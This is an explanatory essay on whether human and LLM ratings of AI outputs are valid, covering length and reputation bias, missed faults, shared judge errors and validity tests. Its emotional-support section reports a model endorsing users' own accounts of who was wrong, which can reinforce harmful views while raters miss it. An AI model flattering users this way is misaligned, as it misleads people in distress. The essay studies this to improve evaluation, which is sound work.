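Length can have a similar effect. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a forecasting tournament in which people estimated the chances of political and economic events and explained their reasoning. These explanations were written by humans, not models, but unlike most model outputs, each came with a forecast that could later be checked against what happened. Other forecasters rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness on a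 five-point scale, without seeing the forecasts.

Agreement between raters was low, with an average kappa of 0.24 and an average correlation of 0.33. But each explanation had about 11 ratings, so by the Spearman–Brown formula their average should have a reliability of about 0.85 and could correlate with accuracy at up to 0.92. The actual correlation was 0.07. The average rating correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), which was almost unrelated to accuracy (−0.03).

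The features raters liked tended to be features of accurate forecasts, such as reliance on facts, but raters misjudged how much weight to give each one. When Karvetski and colleagues used length and 50 patterns of reasoning to predict the ratings, length had the largest weight. When they used the same features to predict accuracy, the largest weight was a negative one for extreme confidence, which raters had given almost no weight.

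Luck explains part of the low correlation, since a sensible forecast of 10% will still turn out badly one time in ten. But luck can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o identified the same reasoning patterns in each explanation, and a score based on them correlated with accuracy at 0.23 on the same forecasts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the raters, because the researchers had fitted the score to the accuracy of earlier forecasts, while the raters were judging usefulness against a checklist.

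People did better in a separate forecasting study, where they rated how helpful each explanation was for updating their own forecasts. Their average ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly higher than the automatic score's 0.16. When the researchers averaged over many forecasts by the same person, the automatic score again had the higher correlation, at 0.46 against 0.33. Human ratings of explanations therefore carry some information about accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the question and the setting.

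Raters who know which model they are rating can also share a bias before they read any of its output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six models for three tasks. Beforehand, they saw a page that described the model accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. People who saw the flattering description expected the model to be more intelligent (5.46 out of 7) than those who saw the unflattering one did (4.79). After a full session with the model, the gap was smaller but had not disappeared.

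The description of the model had no significant effect on the quality of people's finished work, which depended on the model they had actually used. Changes in their ratings were only weakly related to that quality. On two measures of how people saw the model, the standardised coefficients were −0.01 and 0.11 for the quality of the work, and 0.47 and 0.50 for whether the model had met expectations.

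The contrast is probably exaggerated. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated only about 0.30 with human raters', so a real effect of quality would look smaller than it was. Asking whether a model met expectations is also very similar to asking how much one's opinion of it changed. Still, the effect of reputation on first impressions is convincing because people were randomly assigned to the descriptions. Morabito and colleagues didn't measure agreement, but if everyone on a panel has read the same enthusiastic announcement, it will push all their ratings in the same direction.

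They recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring people's expectations. Their suggestion that public leaderboards partly measure expectations applies less to Arena than to ratings of named products, because Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. It could still apply when users recognise a model by its style.

### Faults that most of the panel misses

Sometimes few raters notice the feature that matters, which is a different problem from rewarding the wrong one. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in emotional support. GPT-5.6 answered Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. One behaviour they studied was endorsement, where the response accepts the user's account of why something happened or who was in the wrong. Endorsement can sound kind while reinforcing a mistaken or harmful view of events.

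Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public judged the responses, with about three of the public raters judging each response. The table shows how often a majority of a response's public raters noticed a behaviour that both trained raters had marked as present.

| Behaviour | Noticed by a majority of the public | Single-rater ICC, public | Weighted κ, trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
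| Soothing | 86% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Offering another perspective | 67% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Endorsing the user's account | 60% | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The model endorsed users' accounts more when it played a friend than when it played a therapist, but the public rated the two versions almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A developer who relied on those ratings would have no reason to prefer either version.

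The 60% is 18 cases out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 75%, and the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement. The members of the public were paid to judge responses to strangers' posts, so people in distress might notice more or less than they did. Endorsement isn't always a fault, because sometimes the user really has been wronged. The helpfulness ratings may well be valid as ratings of how helpful a response feels, but not as evidence that it contains no endorsement.

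Agreement among judges can hide errors even when the judges come from different companies. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), the task was to respond to HealthBench conversations with the second half of the user's last message missing. A good response would acknowledge the gap or ask about it. Four LLM judges from four companies decided whether responses did so, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65. Afrasyab, who is a physician, and two independent clinicians then labelled 50 of the responses without seeing the judges' verdicts.

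All four judges approved 31 of the 50 responses. The stricter clinician accepted 74% of those and the more lenient one 84%. Errors that the judges share explain much of this disagreement with the clinicians. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 responses, and all four judges approved eight of those 24. If each judge had approved those 24 at the same rate but made errors independently, all four would have approved about two.

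The judges were also unanimous more often where they differed more from the human raters. When the shortened message lacked necessary information, they were unanimous on 88% of responses and their approval rate was 27 percentage points higher than the human consensus, compared with 65% and 14 points when the message could still be answered.

With 50 responses, these percentages are rough. The clinicians also differed from each other (kappa 0.47), so the size of the judges' error depends on which clinician is right. Unanimous rejection was more trustworthy, because both clinicians rejected all six responses that every judge had rejected. If judges share a bias towards leniency, their agreement can be good evidence when they reject a response but weak evidence when they accept it.

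### What low agreement shows

The average rating can be accurate even when raters agree little, because independent errors mostly cancel. With a single-rater reliability of 0.10, the average of 50 raters has a reliability of 0.85, and if the raters shared no bias, that average would correlate with quality at 0.92.

The ratings of endorsement come close to a real example. With an ICC of 0.08, the average of three members of the public would have a reliability of about 0.21, so its correlation with any other measure could be no higher than about 0.45. Yet Chi and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.41 between the public's average and the trained raters' average, about the same as between the two trained raters. The interval for the ICC includes zero, so it is unclear how close the average came to its limit. But the public's ratings do seem to have contained useful information that was lost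 in the majority vote. If only one rater in three notices strong endorsement, the average goes up, but the majority verdict is still "absent".

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people's ratings of individual responses had only modest reliability. But when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model, the averages had a mean correlation of 0.51 with those from LLM judges. The researchers correctly argue that pure noise could not produce such a correlation, but a bias that people share with LLM judges could. The correlation is therefore better evidence that the averages are reliable than that they are valid.

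Disagreement between raters can improve their average. Suppose two raters' scores each correlate with quality at 0.50. If their scores correlate with each other at 0.90, their average correlates with quality at only 0.51, because the second rater adds almost no information. If that correlation is 0.30, their average reaches 0.62, because each rater notices things the other misses. The paper on patient questionnaires describes the same tension between questions that correlate strongly with one another, which make a questionnaire look more reliable, and questions that overlap less, which are better for predicting an outcome.

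Low agreement can also mean that there is no single quality to measure. The psychiatrists who rated mental health responses disagreed systematically, which Jafari and colleagues attribute to different clinical frameworks. Adding raters would not solve this kind of problem. Suppose 60% of people give a certain style of answer a point more than average and 40% give it a point less. A large panel's mean score will settle reliably at 0.2 points above average, but that number reflects the mix of people on the panel. If the proportions were reversed, it would settle just as reliably at 0.2 points below.

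Repeated items help to show whether raters disagree because of random errors or because they apply competing standards. Adding raters and reporting the average makes sense if the errors are random, but reporting a separate score for each standard makes more sense if the standards compete. In either case, a study with only one or two ratings per output can't rely on errors cancelling, and the square-root limit applies in full.

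### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement deserves the most weight when raters work separately, have varied backgrounds, and do well on outputs with known correct verdicts. If passes and fails are equally common, three independent raters who are each right 80% of the time will be right on about 98% of the outputs where they all agree. A critic of such a verdict needs to identify an error that all three raters are likely to make.

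Agreement among raters from different backgrounds is stronger evidence of validity when they are unlikely to make the same error. A pharmacist, a nurse and a patient have different training and different reasons to care about an answer, so if all three independently say that a dosage instruction is clear, it probably is. But a confident tone and a familiar brand affect people from most backgrounds, so choosing varied raters offers little protection against these influences.

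Researchers can use items with known answers to measure whether raters' errors are independent, instead of assuming it. They can mark each rater right or wrong on every known item, calculate the average correlation between raters' errors, and convert it to an equivalent number of independent votes, as in the earlier calculation for nine LLM judges. At a correlation of 0.1, ten raters' votes are equivalent to about five independent votes.

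People's ratings may be more independent than those of LLMs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* puts its LLM panel at 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes on three sets of sentences, and lists figures of 4.0 to 5.8 for people. But those figures again leave out any mistake that most people made. Repeated ratings from one model add even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, ten were equivalent to 1.116 independent ratings and 20 to only 1.123.

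Raters who do well on items with known answers don't always do well on other items. Researchers tend to choose known items whose answers are obvious, and raters who spot every obvious error may still share a bias about subtle ones. Agreement also doesn't show that the rating scale works, since Sachdeva and Boudol found a high alpha on a question whose thresholds were out of order.

The kind of agreement a researcher measures also matters. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared LLM ratings of people's conversations with those people's own answers to a depression questionnaire. How consistently a rater answered related questions about one person was almost unrelated to its accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.02). Accuracy was better predicted by how well the ratings held up when the researchers reworded the questions (0.71). The reason may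 be that a rater can answer every question consistently from one vague impression, whereas rewording the questions exposes impressions that depend on the wording. These raters were models, so the result only suggests that the same is true of people, but this would be easy to test.

For some qualities, agreement is close to validity. If "helpful" means that users feel helped, the rating is supposed to measure users' reactions, so a representative group of users can't all be wrong. Agreement doesn't establish validity when someone uses the same ratings to support a different claim, such as that the answers are accurate, safe or good for the user in the long run.

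### Testing validity directly

Stanford AIMS Lab defines a measurement as valid for a quality if the quality exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The most direct test of validity is therefore to change the quality and see whether the ratings change with it.

To test whether raters detect errors, a researcher can take good outputs, add one error to a copy of each, and give the two versions to different raters, so that nobody can find the error by comparing them. The same design can test for shared bias by changing the tone or length while leaving the content alone. Suppose a false claim lowers the average score by 0.3 and a confident tone raises it by 0.5. A confident false answer would then score higher on average than a cautious true one, even if the raters agreed closely.

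Each edit must change only one thing. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious, the share of answers that raters marked as refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, so the researchers had to count the errors themselves. Editing finished answers by hand avoids much of this problem. Planted errors should also resemble the mistakes that models make, or the test will only show that raters can find artificial ones.

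Later outcomes are a stronger test when they exist. A researcher can check whether highly rated code still works a month later, or whether customers who received highly rated answers had to ask again. Single outcomes depend on luck, so this takes a lot of data. In the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, human ratings correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, but at 0.40 with forecasters' accuracy when the researchers averaged over at least ten rated explanations per person. People also rarely use outputs with low ratings. If only the best-rated answers reach customers, restriction of range will make the ratings look less valid than they are.

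An expert who checks an output against sources can find faults that a normal reading would miss. The expert opens every reference, reruns calculations and looks up the guideline, preferably before seeing the panel's scores. This is expensive, so it makes sense to check a random sample of the outputs that the whole panel liked, because nobody would otherwise question them. If an expert checks 60 of them and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors among such outputs is probably below 5%. In the invented example, the first check would reveal the problem.

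Without supporting evidence, an expert's opinion is just one more rating. Two clinicians in Afrasyab's study read the same 50 responses, and one approved 52% of them while the other approved 70%, so the correct approval rate is uncertain. Looking up a source can show whether a citation exists, but not how much uncertainty a good doctor should express.

Finally, researchers can check whether ratings correlate with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity) and much less with measures of different qualities (discriminant validity). For instance, ratings of factual accuracy should rise as a fact-checker's error count falls, but they should not rise with length among answers with the same number of errors.

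Random error lowers all these correlations, so a weak one isn't necessarily a sign of invalid ratings. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

For the two SummEval panels' coherence ratings, the correction gives 0.04 / √(0.79 × 0.83) = 0.05, so noise doesn't explain why the panels differ. But the correction can't remove a shared bias, because the bias is part of the reliable variation.

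A failure of discriminant validity can be easy to miss in normal use. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters responses that belonged to different prompts, the raters correctly marked them as less relevant. But they also reported more factual errors in these responses, although the instructions told them to judge whether the facts were true regardless of the request. Part of what they recorded as inaccuracy was therefore irrelevance, and researchers who used only matching prompts and responses would not have detected this.
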